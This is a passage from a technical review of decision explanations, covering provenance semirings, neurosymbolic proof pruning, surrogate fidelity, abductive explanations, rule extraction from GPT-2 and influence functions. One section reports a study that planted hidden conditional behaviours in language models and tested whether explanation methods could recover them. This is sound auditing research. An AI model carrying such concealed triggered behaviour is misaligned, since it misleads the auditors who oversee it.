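A compact notation can record all the proof trees for a decision at once. Each stored fact carries a *tag*. The system multiplies the tags of facts that a rule uses together, and adds the results for alternative ways to reach the same conclusion. Any set of tags will work if these two operations follow some familiar laws of arithmetic, such as that the order of adding or multiplying doesn't matter and that multiplication distributes over addition. Mathematicians call such a structure a *semiring*, and Green and colleagues introduced provenance semirings to database research in 2007.

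Rules can carry tags too. Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, do this by adding an extra fact to the rule's conditions and tagging that fact. For the loan, let *p*, *d* and *i* be the tags of the facts that Alex is a person, has debts of $2,000 and has an income of $5,000. Let *q* be the tag of the ratio rule and *r* the tag of the refusal rule. Then:

- ratio of 0.40: q × p × d × i
- refusal: r × p × (q × p × d × i) = q × r × p² × d × i

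The square appears because both rules check that Alex is a person. Dana's refusal has a second derivation, from the credit score. If *s* is the tag of the score and *c* the tag of the credit rule, and that rule also checks for a person, the expression for Dana is:

q × r × p² × d × i + c × p × s

The meaning of this expression depends on the tags and on how the two operations are defined. *Lineage* is the set of everything that contributed to a result in any derivation, while *why-provenance* keeps the derivations separate. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Milani and Pieris, 2026) defines why-provenance by collecting the stored facts at the ends of each proof tree's branches into a set, then listing the resulting sets. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Vieira, 2023) defines semirings for both lineage and why-provenance.

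| Reading | Joint use (×) | Alternatives (+) | Alex | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Merge the sets | Merge the sets | {q, r, p, d, i} | {q, r, p, d, i, c, s} |
| Why-provenance | Merge each set on one side with each set on the other | Keep all the sets | {q, r, p, d, i} | {q, r, p, d, i} and {c, p, s} |

Alex's decision has only one derivation, so lineage and why-provenance contain the same items. Dana was refused on two separate grounds. Lineage lists every fact and rule involved in her refusal as a single set, while why-provenance groups them by ground, so why-provenance is the one to use when someone wants to know what would overturn a decision.

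The same expression also works with numbers. *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (2021) gives an example with two derivations of a path from Paris to London, which have weights 1 and 3. It adds the weights of facts used jointly and, to combine alternatives, takes the smaller weight, so the result is 1. With probabilities, the expression can count the same doubt twice. For example, if the system were only 90% sure that Alex was a person, p² would be 0.81. Scallop can avoid this by keeping the facts themselves in the tag and calculating the probability at the end.

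Rules that feed into themselves create another difficulty, because one conclusion can have infinitely many proof trees. In an example from Calautti and colleagues, node *a* of a network leads to *b*, *c* and *d*, while *b* and *c* together lead back to *a*. A proof that *d* is reachable can go directly from *a* to *d*, or it can first go through *b* and *c* and back to *a* any number of times. The detour brings in facts that are irrelevant to *d*. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) points out that when there are infinitely many proof trees, the provenance expression can be infinite as well. One remedy it discusses is to consider only the proof trees with the fewest levels.

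Why-provenance stays finite, since a finite database has only finitely many sets of facts, but it can be far too long to read. Calautti and colleagues propose showing a few explanations that differ as much as possible. They measure the distance between two explanations by counting the facts that appear in only one of them. Dana's two sets of facts, {p, d, i} and {p, s}, have a distance of 3. Finding the most varied selection is hard even for a program with a single rule, and the exact method was practical only for up to three explanations. An approximate method that guarantees at least half the best possible variety usually took well under a second.

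### Adding the source cases

So far, neither the tags nor the trees from s(CASP) name any training cases; the tags name only facts and rules. If the rules came from cases, one can replace a rule's tag with an expression for the cases that produced the rule.

Suppose that the lender had learned its debt limit from past borrowers instead of writing it by hand. Two borrowers, *a₁* and *a₂*, defaulted with ratios of 0.38 and 0.42. A third, *b*, repaid with a ratio of 0.34, the highest of anyone who repaid. The learner refuses everyone above that ratio, so with two decimal places, refusals begin at 0.35. Either of the defaults would have been enough for the learner to create the rule, and *b* set its bound. The tag *r* therefore becomes (a₁ + a₂) × b, and Alex's refusal becomes:

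q × p² × d × i × (a₁ + a₂) × b

The why-provenance now contains two sets, {q, p, d, i, a₁, b} and {q, p, d, i, a₂, b}. In words, the system refused Alex because debts of $2,000 and an income of $5,000 give a ratio of 0.40, which is above the limit of 0.35. The limit exists because two borrowers defaulted at higher ratios, and it is set at 0.35 because another borrower repaid at 0.34. The ratio rule keeps its own tag because it is a definition and did not come from any cases.

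Setting a case's tag to zero shows what depends on it. Without *a₁*, the expression still has a term containing *a₂*, so the refusal still has support. Without *b*, the whole expression becomes zero and this rule loses its support. Alex could still be refused, though, because a learner run again without *b* would produce a different rule. If the next-highest ratio among borrowers who repaid was 0.30, refusals would begin at 0.31 and Alex would still be over the limit. The algebra tracks derivations from a fixed set of rules, so it cannot replace rerunning the learner.

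Listing the cases behind a rule can also reveal that the rule is weak. Rule 3 of the income program applies to people in farming or fishing who are older than 62 but no older than 63, with an education level above 12 and capital gains above $5,013. The trace for such a person would look as well supported as the one for person 30. A rule this narrow is probably based on only a few records, and listing them would make that obvious.

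Developers also need to record manual changes to the rules. Wang and Gupta point out that someone who finds an unreasonable rule can edit it directly, without retraining the program. After such an edit, the original cases no longer fully account for the rule, so its tag should include the edit and who made it.

### Keeping only the most probable proofs

*Neurosymbolic* systems join neural networks to logical rules. Typically, a network turns an image or text into facts with probabilities, and the system uses the rules to draw conclusions from them. Li and colleagues tested one such system, Scallop, on problems including a simplified Pac-Man game on a grid of 25 cells. A network takes the image of each cell and produces facts such as "the actor is in cell (2, 3)", with a probability of 0.96. The system then uses the rules to find a move that starts an enemy-free path to the goal. After 50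 training games it succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a purely neural system after 50,000 games. Scallop had some advantage because the programmers had written the rules of the game into its version.

The number of possible proofs grows quickly in such problems, and computing an exact probability from all of them can take too long. Scallop can therefore keep only the *k* most probable proofs for each conclusion, where a proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its facts. The user chooses *k*, and Li and colleagues report that 1 works well for many applications and 3 is usually a good choice. To run such programs on graphics processors, *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) keeps only one proof for each conclusion, picking the more probable whenever it finds two. It ran 5.3 times as fast as Scallop on average.

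Suppose a network reads Dana's loan application from scanned documents and assigns a probability of 0.9 to its reading of the debts, 0.8 to the income and 0.7 to the credit score. If these readings are independent, the proof from the debt ratio has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the proof from the credit score has a probability of 0.70. The probability that at least one proof holds is 1 − (0.28 × 0.30), or about 0.92. A system that keeps only the most probable proof would report 0.72 and explain the refusal by the debt ratio alone. If the lender sends anything below 0.9 to a human reviewer, this system would send Dana's application for review, while one that counts both proofs would not.

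This explanation would still be faithful in one sense, because the system did compute its answer only from that proof. But the size of the error is hard to predict. As *DPNL* (2026) explains, *k* sets the number of proofs that Scallop keeps, while the error depends on how much probability the discarded proofs carried. With ten independent proofs that each have a probability of 0.3, the true probability is about 0.97. Keeping one proof gives 0.30, and keeping three gives about 0.66.

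Discarding proofs early can also lose a conclusion altogether. Suppose Scallop, with *k* set to 1, keeps a proof that depends on a certain cell being empty and drops a slightly less probable proof that does not. If a later step requires that cell to be occupied, it conflicts with the kept proof and Scallop removes the combined proof, although the dropped proof would have worked.

*On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) argues that approximations without guarantees undermine confidence in the model's reliability, one of the main attractions of these systems. It offers a method for computing exact probabilities and a faster version that keeps the error within a limit the user sets. Either would give Dana's lender a more trustworthy probability, but the explanation would also have to list both proofs, which an accurate probability does not guarantee.

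### When a complete trace is little help

A trace can be complete and faithful and still explain very little. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a decision tree that learns to classify points as above or below the line y = x. Each test compares one feature with a fixed number, so the tree can only make horizontal and vertical cuts and has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase of many small rules. Sheh and Monteath consider these rules as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

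If points are spread evenly over a square, the best staircase of 25 equal steps still puts 1% of them on the wrong side of the line y = x. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 250 steps. With 25 steps, the trace for the point x = 0.51 and y = 0.55 would be that x is between 0.48 and 0.52 and y is above 0.50, so the point is above the line. This is accurate, but nobody could tell from it that the rule was "y is greater than x".

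The loan system would have the same problem without its ratio rule. A tree given only debts and incomes would have to approximate the line where debt is 35% of income, and Alex's trace would include an income band and a debt threshold that had no meaning of their own. Because someone defined the ratio in advance, one comparison is enough. Whether a trace is informative therefore depends on the terms its rules use as well as on the tracing.

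Proofs can also be too long to read. In the Pac-Man game, the proof for a move must show that every cell along the path is free of enemies. Lobster allows up to 300 facts in a single proof, which was enough for all of its test problems but is far more than most people would read. Seneviratne and colleagues offer a shorter format that shows only the last rule and the facts it used. In its simplest version, the explanation is that Alex is not eligible because Alex is a person and has a ratio of 0.4. This omits the limit on the ratio and makes being a person sound like grounds for refusal. The expandable trees that s(CASP) can produce seem a better solution, since readers can start with the last step and open the branches they doubt.

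The most serious gap appears when a neural network supplies the facts. The trace for a Pac-Man move ends with entries such as the 0.96 for the actor's position, and no rule explains that number. If the network mistook a ghost for the goal, every later step could still be logically valid. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026), a proposal for systems that retrieve information for language models, recommends labeling each statement as a base fact with a source, a conclusion derived from such facts, or a hypothesis. Under this scheme, no neural score, however high, can turn a hypothesis into a certified fact. Wang and Wu also prove that derived conclusions are true if the source facts and the rules are correct, but stress that the proof cannot establish that either is correct.

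Some systems can trace only some of their decisions. Wielinga and Heyninck's medical system uses a conventional classifier's prediction when the classifier is more than 60% confident, and otherwise uses FOLD-R++ rules. It generates an explanation only when the rules correct the classifier's prediction. On the heart data, this raised the accuracy of a support vector machine classifier from about 64% to 71%. The rules alone were right 74% of the time, so using them for every patient would have been more accurate and given every patient a trace. A neural network alone reached about 81%, but its predictions came with no rules to trace.

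## Extracting rules from a neural network

A neural network has no written rules to trace, so anyone who wants a rule for one of its decisions has to extract it. Researchers can fit a readable surrogate model to the network's behavior, prove that certain inputs were enough to guarantee the decision, or look for rules in the network's internal activity.

### Imitating the network with a surrogate

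A surrogate learns from the network instead of the original data. A developer feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs, and trains a rule learner on these pairs. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik developed in the 1990s, builds a decision tree this way. *NN2Rules* (2022) explains that TREPAN queries the network for extra examples when choosing how to split the tree. The extra examples help because each split leaves fewer of the original ones to learn from, and the network can label as many new ones as needed.

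TREPAN treats the network as a black box. DeepRED, from 2016, works through the network layer by layer and combines the results into rules that map inputs to outputs. It adapted CRED, an earlier method, to networks with many layers. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a review of both approaches, reports that black-box methods take less computing time.

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. Suppose a lender's network refuses everyone who missed a payment in the past year and ignores everything else. The lender doesn't know this. It fits a surrogate, which refuses everyone with a debt ratio of 0.35 or more. For 1,000 imaginary applicants, the results are:

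| Debt ratio | Missed a payment? | Applicants | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or more | Yes | 300 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.35 or more | No | 20 | Approve | Refuse |
| Below 0.35 | Yes | 30 | Refuse | Approve |
| Below 0.35 | No | 650 | Approve | Approve |

The surrogate and the network agree on 950 applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 95%. Erin, who has a ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment, is in the top row. The surrogate attributes her refusal to her debts, but the network refused her because of the missed payment. If she paid down her debts, she would move to the third row and the network would still refuse her. The surrogate also gives the wrong reason for the other 299 people in her row.

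Fidelity is high here only because debts and missed payments usually occur together. If the lender tested equal numbers of applicants from each row, fidelity would drop to 50%. Fidelity can also look good when one outcome is common. A surrogate that approved everyone would match the network 67% of the time.

Researchers often correct for this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. The lender's surrogate would still score 0.89, so a better measure of agreement does not reveal the wrong reason.

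### Testing surrogates on planted rules

Checking a surrogate's reasons normally requires knowing the network's real ones. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) met this requirement by planting rules in five language models. The models wrote explanations of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Whenever a topic met a certain condition, a program added an instruction to the prompt. In the simplest case, the model had to answer in one sentence unless it had earlier given the topic the top score for how common it was.

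Sovrano then tried to recover the conditions from numerical scores for the topics and answers. One method was an ordinary decision tree. Another, RuleFit, grows many trees, turns their branches into rules and keeps the most predictive ones. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, also estimates how much each input contributes to the output and favors rules that use the most important inputs.

RuleFit and RuleSHAP had almost the same fidelity. The topics their top-ranked rules picked out agreed with those picked out by the planted conditions, with a median MCC of 0.75 for RuleFit and 0.76 for RuleSHAP. But RuleSHAP's top rule matched the planted condition exactly in 57% of tests, compared with 31% for RuleFit and none for the decision trees, a difference between the two methods that fidelity alone would have missed. Exact matching is a strict test, since a rule with different wording but the same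 effect counts as a miss.

RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. Sovrano knew which ones to look for, but an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not. The planted conditions were unusually clear-cut because a program applied them exactly, and the behavior a model learns on its own may not follow such exact conditions.

### A surrogate made of arguments

ARIA is a surrogate that represents an agent's behavior as arguments for and against an action. Alcaraz designed it to justify the actions of agents whose workings are hidden (*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2026). ARIA needs a log of what the agent perceived in each situation and whether it took a particular action, such as turning right.

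From the log, ARIA builds a graph in which each possible observation is an argument that can attack other arguments. Two further arguments are always present. One stands for taking the action, and the other is a standing objection to it. To explain a decision, ARIA goes through these steps:

1. It removes every observation that was not true in the situation.
2. It accepts all arguments that nothing attacks and rejects the arguments they attack.
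3. It accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes.
4. If it has accepted the argument for the action, it predicts that the agent acted.

When the prediction matches what the agent did, the arguments that defended the action serve as the explanation. Alcaraz illustrates this with a dataset of car ratings, where the action is rating a car as very good. One such car has three doors, which counts against it, but its five or more seats defeat that objection. Its medium price attacks the standing objection. The explanation cites the price, the seats and the medium luggage space.

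ARIA searches for a graph by starting with only the argument for the action and trying changes one attack at a time. It ranks graphs by how few wrong predictions they make and breaks ties by choosing the one with fewer attacks. Its accuracy averaged 91.5% on six public datasets. The labels were things like medical diagnoses and types of wine, not the decisions of a black-box agent, so the result shows that ARIA can learn from labeled cases but does not measure its fidelity to an agent.

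Alcaraz also trained two versions of ARIA on choices from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Both versions were right 98.4% of the time on the same test data. In one scenario, both produced justifications for saving two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally. The basic version's justification contained two reasons: the two people were crossing legally, and neither choice would save more children. The other version's contained only the legal crossing, and nothing in its graph could have outweighed that reason. Their equal accuracy therefore didn't show whether children would have made a difference.

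### Proving that some inputs were enough

A surrogate's rule may fail on inputs nobody tested. Researchers can avoid this problem by finding which input values were enough to guarantee the network's decision. Suppose the network outputs c for the input x₁ = v₁, x₂ = v₂ and so on. A set of these values is *sufficient* if fixing them guarantees the output c, whatever the other values are. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an *abductive explanation* as a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any value were removed.

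For Erin, the abductive explanation is the missed payment. Her high debt ratio cannot be an abductive explanation, because the network approved 20 people with high ratios. The rule "refuse anyone who missed a payment" agrees with the network on every applicant it covers, unlike the surrogate's rule.

A decision can have more than one abductive explanation. Suppose another lender's network has three yes-or-no inputs. It refuses anyone who missed a payment, and anyone who has both a high debt ratio and a new job. Frank has all three problems. To explain his refusal, a program starts with all three values fixed and tries to free them one at a time:

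| Value to free | Values still fixed | Could the network approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | High ratio, new job | No | Drop it |
| High ratio | New job | Yes | Keep it |
| New job | High ratio | Yes | Keep it |

The explanation is that Frank has a high ratio and a new job. If the program had tried to free the high ratio first, it would have dropped both the ratio and the job, leaving only the missed payment. Both explanations are correct, and the order of the checks determines which one Frank receives.

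*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) therefore distinguishes a *minimal* explanation, which contains nothing redundant, from a *minimum-size* one, which is as short as possible. Both of Frank's explanations are minimal, but only the missed payment is minimum-size. But the shortest explanation is not always the most useful. Like Dana, the earlier applicant with two grounds for refusal, Frank could fix the one problem the lender mentioned and still not get the loan.

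A *contrastive explanation* would serve Frank better. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a minimal set of values whose change would alter the decision. Frank has two such sets, because he needs a clean payment record plus either a lower debt ratio or more time in his job.

### The cost of a proof

With three inputs, a program can try every combination. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, and many networks take hundreds or thousands of inputs with far more than two possible values. Researchers therefore translate the network into mathematical constraints, and a solver looks for any setting of the freed inputs that would make another output score higher than the current one. This still takes a lot of computation for large networks, and the program has to repeat the check for every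 input it tries to free.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation needed by merging neurons to create a smaller network. The smaller network gives a range for each output that is certain to contain the original network's value. Suppose the range for "refuse" is 0.6 to 0.9 and the range for "approve" is 0.1 to 0.4. The original network must then refuse, so a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive and the program has to use a more detailed network.

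*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses a weaker guarantee that covers only inputs within a set distance of the original. In an image, for example, the other pixels might be allowed to become slightly lighter or darker but not to change completely. Such an explanation can be useful, but it is not a general rule, because the network might decide differently if those pixels changed more.

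The full guarantee can be stronger than necessary because it covers every combination of values within the allowed ranges, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old who has held a job for 30 years. An explanation may have to include an extra value just to rule out such a case. The proof also depends only on the network's inputs and outputs, so it does not describe how the network reached its decision.

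### Rules inside a language model

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules in the internal workings of GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, components called *attention heads* combine information from that token and earlier ones, giving some tokens more weight than others. Friedman and colleagues broke the output of each head into *features*, which are patterns that are active in some texts and inactive in others. They then described when a feature is active using three types of rule:

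- A *skip-gram rule* links two tokens that need not be next to each other. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An *absence rule* describes something that suppresses the feature. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A *counting rule* applies only if a word appears often enough, or more often than another word.

All three can arise from the same calculation. An attention head multiplies each token's contribution by its weight and adds up the results, and the weights always sum to 1. Suppose "Vancouver" contributes 1 to the "English" feature and "Montreal" contributes −0.5, but "Montreal" receives three times as much weight. Ignoring all other tokens:

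- One "Vancouver" gives 1, so the feature is active.
- One of each gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = −0.125, so the feature is inactive.
- Two "Vancouvers" and one "Montreal" give 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1, so the feature is active again.

"Montreal" therefore suppresses the feature, but a second "Vancouver" is enough to overcome it.

To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each head and used the rules to predict whether a feature would be active in a given text. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less well. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. It left out weak activations, where a rule would be more likely to fail.

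The absence rules reveal a problem with explaining a feature by showing texts that activate it. One feature seemed to respond to the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppressed it. Someone who looked only at texts that activated the feature would probably miss this. When the researchers added suppressing words to other texts, activity fell further with each copy. The paper is inconsistent about how many features have such words, reporting over a fourth, over a third and a majority in different places.

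These rules are still a long way from explaining a model's answer. A hundred rules for a single feature is a lot to read, and an answer depends on many features. The rules also describe only the attention heads, not the layers that process information between them.

### Checking a rule by disabling parts of the network

A rule that predicts a network's behavior may still have nothing to do with how the network works, as the lender's surrogate showed. MechaRule, a method from Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, addresses this by interfering with the network. For arithmetic, it works as follows:

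1. A language model compares problems that the tested model got right and wrong, and suggests properties that might matter, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". RuleSHAP combines these into candidate rules for when the model succeeds.
2. The program disables groups of internal activations by replacing their values with averages. It measures how many answers change when a candidate rule applies and how many change when it doesn't.
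3. If a group might affect at least 20% of answers in either set, the program splits the group in half and tests both halves. It continues until it reaches single activations.
4. For each influential activation, RuleSHAP learns a new rule that predicts which answers will change when that activation is disabled. The researchers then check the rule on new problems.

The researchers counted a rule as a good predictor if its MCC on the new problems was at least 0.70. The arithmetic results were:

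| Model | Problems solved | Influential activations | Activations with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

Across the six combinations of model and task in the main study, 399 of 1,749 influential activations had a good rule. The researchers knew that the other 77% mattered but could not predict well when they would matter.

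The strong result for Qwen2-7B may be fragile. When the researchers selected and scored the rules on all the available problems, only 41 of the model's 135 activations reached the same standard, even though rules normally score better on the data used to select them. GPT-J solved so few problems that its result provides little evidence about successful arithmetic.

An activation can also have a large effect on a model's answers without being closely tied to a particular rule. In one test on Qwen2-7B, disabling a single activation in an early layer made the model get wrong 97% of the problems it had answered correctly where the rule applied, and all of those where it didn't. The model evidently needed this activation for arithmetic in general.

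The candidate rules from the first step helped the search only modestly. Sovrano and colleagues found good final rules for 399 activations using the candidate rules, and for 342 when they instead grouped the problems by similarities in the model's internal activity. When they scrambled the data before learning the candidate rules, they found good final rules for 124.

MechaRule provides stronger evidence than a surrogate because it shows that changing part of the network changes the answers. However, its final rules describe when an activation is needed; they do not show that the model follows those rules. Sovrano and colleagues similarly note that their evidence does not prove that the underlying mechanism is uniquely rule-based.

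### Why extracted rules have no source cases

GenEth's clauses came directly from the ethicist's cases, so a developer could work out what each case contributed. An extracted rule comes only indirectly from the network's training cases, because those cases were used to adjust the network's weights and the rule was written afterward to describe the trained network.

A surrogate's training cases can't serve as the source cases for the network's decision, because the network didn't learn from them. The lender's surrogate learned from applicants and the network's decisions about them, while the network learned from past borrowers and whether they repaid. Removing an applicant from the surrogate's data might change the surrogate's rule but would not affect the network.

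The lender could search the training data for borrowers with debt ratios of 0.35 or more and show them to Erin as support for the rule. But these borrowers would not be the rule's source cases, because the network never used a debt rule. Even if the lender had the correct rule, about missed payments, a list of borrowers who missed payments would not show which of them had shaped the network's behavior. To find out, the lender would have to retrain the network without some of them, or estimate the effect of doing so.

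## Finding the training cases that influenced a network

*Leave-one-out retraining* means retraining a network without one case and comparing its outputs with the original network's. If the lender's network gives Erin a 0.90 probability of refusal, and a network trained without a certain past borrower gives her 0.84, that borrower's record added 0.06. A borrower who missed a payment but still repaid could instead lower Erin's probability, and so matter in the same way as the cases that set a clause's bound.

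Retraining a network without each case in turn takes too much computing for a large dataset, as it does with rule learners. *Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing a case without retraining. Frank Hampel introduced them in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the estimate

Training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. The *gradient* for a case z, written g(z), lists how steeply the loss on that case rises or falls as each weight increases. The *Hessian*, H, is a table of the average training loss's curvature, or how quickly its slopes change as the weights change.

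Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the influence function from leave-one-out retraining in these steps:

1. Give one case z an extra weight ε, so that training minimizes the average loss over all n cases plus ε times the loss on z. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels the case's share of the average, which has the same effect as removing it.
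2. Assume that training has reached the lowest point of the loss. All the slopes are zero there, and they must also be zero at the new lowest point after a small change in ε.
3. The extra weight adds ε × g(z) to the slopes, while a shift in θ changes them by H × shift. For these to cancel out, the shift must be −ε × H⁻¹g(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
4. Set ε = −1/n. The estimated shift from removing the case is (1/n) × H⁻¹g(z).
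5. Multiply this shift by the gradient of the output in question, called the *query* q. The estimated change in the query's loss is (1/n) × g(q)ᵀH⁻¹g(z), where ᵀ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

If the result is positive, removing the case would make the output less likely, so the case supported the output. For Erin, the query is her refusal, and the borrowers with the highest scores are those whose records supported it most.

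### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a simple model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on a training case x is ½(θ − x)². If the cases are 1, 2 and 9, the best θ is their mean, 4. Removing the 9 lowers the best θ to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2, so the true shift is −2.5.

The influence function uses only the slopes and curvature of the loss at θ = 4. The slope for each case is θ − x, which gives 3, 2 and −5. The curvature for each case is 1, so the average is also 1. Removing the 9 therefore gives an estimated shift of (1/3) × (−5) = −1.67 and a new θ of about 2.33, compared with the exact value of 1.5.

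The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature from before the 9 was removed. Each case adds 1 to the total curvature, so the total is 3 with all three cases and 2 without the 9. The higher the total, the less θ moves when a case is removed. The correct shift is −5/2, but the influence function divides by the old total and gives −5/3.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying the estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the case's *leverage*, which in this example is its share of the total curvature. The 9 has a leverage of 1/3, so the factor is 1.5 and the corrected shift is exactly −2.5. With 1,000 numbers instead of three, the factor would be about 1.001 and the correction would be unnecessary. But the correction can matter when a model has about as many parameters as cases, or more, because a single case can then supply much of the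 curvature in some direction.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both estimates with the results of retraining on image, text and audio datasets after removing between 0.1% and 5% of the cases. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled version came close. The rescaled version also estimated the effect of a deliberately mislabeled image, such as a car labeled as a truck, more accurately. The models were all logistic regressions, whose training loss has a single lowest point, so the tests do not show how well the correction would work for a whole neural network.

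Estimating the change in an output adds another source of error. Suppose the query is the number 2, so its loss at θ = 4 is ½(4 − 2)² = 2 and the slope of the loss is 2. The estimated change in loss from removing the 9 is 2 × (−1.67) = −3.33, which would make the loss negative, and a squared error can't be negative. The true loss after removal is 0.125. The estimate has the right sign, since the 9 did make the model worse at predicting a 2, but it is too large. Influence scores are therefore safer for ranking cases than for reporting how much each one mattered.

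### Approximations for large models

The formula assumes that training ended at a lowest point of the loss, where it curves upward in every direction. This is usually untrue of neural networks, because developers stop training early and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the standard fixes, such as adding a constant to the curvature, make the score estimate something other than the effect of removing a case.

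The Hessian is also far too large. For a network with 100 million weights, small by current standards, it would have 10 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore replace it with something cheaper or follow the training run:

| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it and compares gradients directly | The loss curves equally in every direction | One gradient per case |
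| TrackStar | Estimates it from how gradients vary across cases and queries | Gradients on the actual training text can stand in for curvature | One extra pass through the training data |
| K-FAC | Uses two small tables for each layer | Layers do not interact, and a layer's inputs are independent of its error signals | One extra pass and more computation |
| EK-FAC | Rescales the K-FAC estimate | Layers do not interact | A second extra pass |
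| Trajectory methods | Use the curvature at each training step | The effect of a small change stays proportional to its size | A record of the training run and a calculation through it |

K-FAC approximates the Hessian with far fewer entries. One layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so it has about 2.4 million weights, and its part of the full Hessian would have more than 5 trillion entries. K-FAC uses a 768 by 768 table for the inputs and a 3,072 by 3,072 table for the error signals, about 10 million entries in all. It also calculates curvature from labels that the network predicts, which in theory tracks the Hessian more closely than using the actual text, as TrackStar does.

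Even the gradients take up too much space, since each contains one number per weight. Sindlinger and colleagues compress them with random projections, which approximately preserve how similar any two gradients are. They then scale every gradient to the same length so that a few cases with unusually large gradients do not dominate. The resulting score is a similarity between −1 and 1 that can rank cases but no longer estimates a change in the output.

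Small choices like these can matter more than the formula. EK-FAC's extra pass hardly changed the results on one retrieval test, where the average scores were 56.1% and 55.9%. But when Sindlinger and colleagues ran K-FAC with a different shortcut for handling many queries, the two sets of scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75. They tested just 16 pairs of queries per type of grammar, so the result suggests that the shortcut can matter but doesn't reliably measure how much.

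### Following the training run

Networks learn in small steps. Each step moves the weights against the gradient of a few cases, and the *learning rate* sets the size of the move. Trajectory methods work out how a case changed the weights at the step that used it and how later steps altered that effect, so they don't need to assume that training reached a lowest point.

Suppose a program estimates a mean, θ, from one number at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, and θ is 4 when it reaches the 9. The slope of the loss is −5, so this step raises θ by 0.5. Every later step moves θ a tenth of the way toward the next number, which also shrinks the remaining effect of the 9 by a tenth. After ten more steps, the effect is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17, so θ would have been 0.17 lower without the step on the 9. In a network, the program calculates the initial shift from the example's whole gradient and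 multiplies it by (I − ηH) at each later step, where η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian at that step, and I is the identity matrix.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, report that this approach tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computation. They also prove that influence functions approximate it when training runs for long enough. TracIn, a trajectory method that takes less computation, leaves out the effect of later steps and adds up gradient similarities from saved versions of the network. MAGIC computes the influence exactly, but according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it needs a separate pass back through the whole training run for every prediction being explained. The paper tries to reduce this computation by estimating the scores for many predictions together.

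A trajectory method can also go wrong by following the wrong training procedure. Most formulas assume plain gradient descent, as in the example above. Developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a formula that accounts for this. To test it, the researchers removed cases from single training steps, completed the training, and compared the true effects with each formula's estimates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a formula put the cases in the right order:

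| Network and task | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

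The first row shows a 500% improvement, but a correlation of 0.09 is still almost useless. Deng and colleagues found that most of the remaining error came from assuming that each training step has a linear effect. This error is larger when the learning rate is high or when a lot of training follows the case. An explanation is therefore more trustworthy if it cites a case from late in a fine-tuning run with a low learning rate than if it cites one from early in training.

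### Removing grammar and facts

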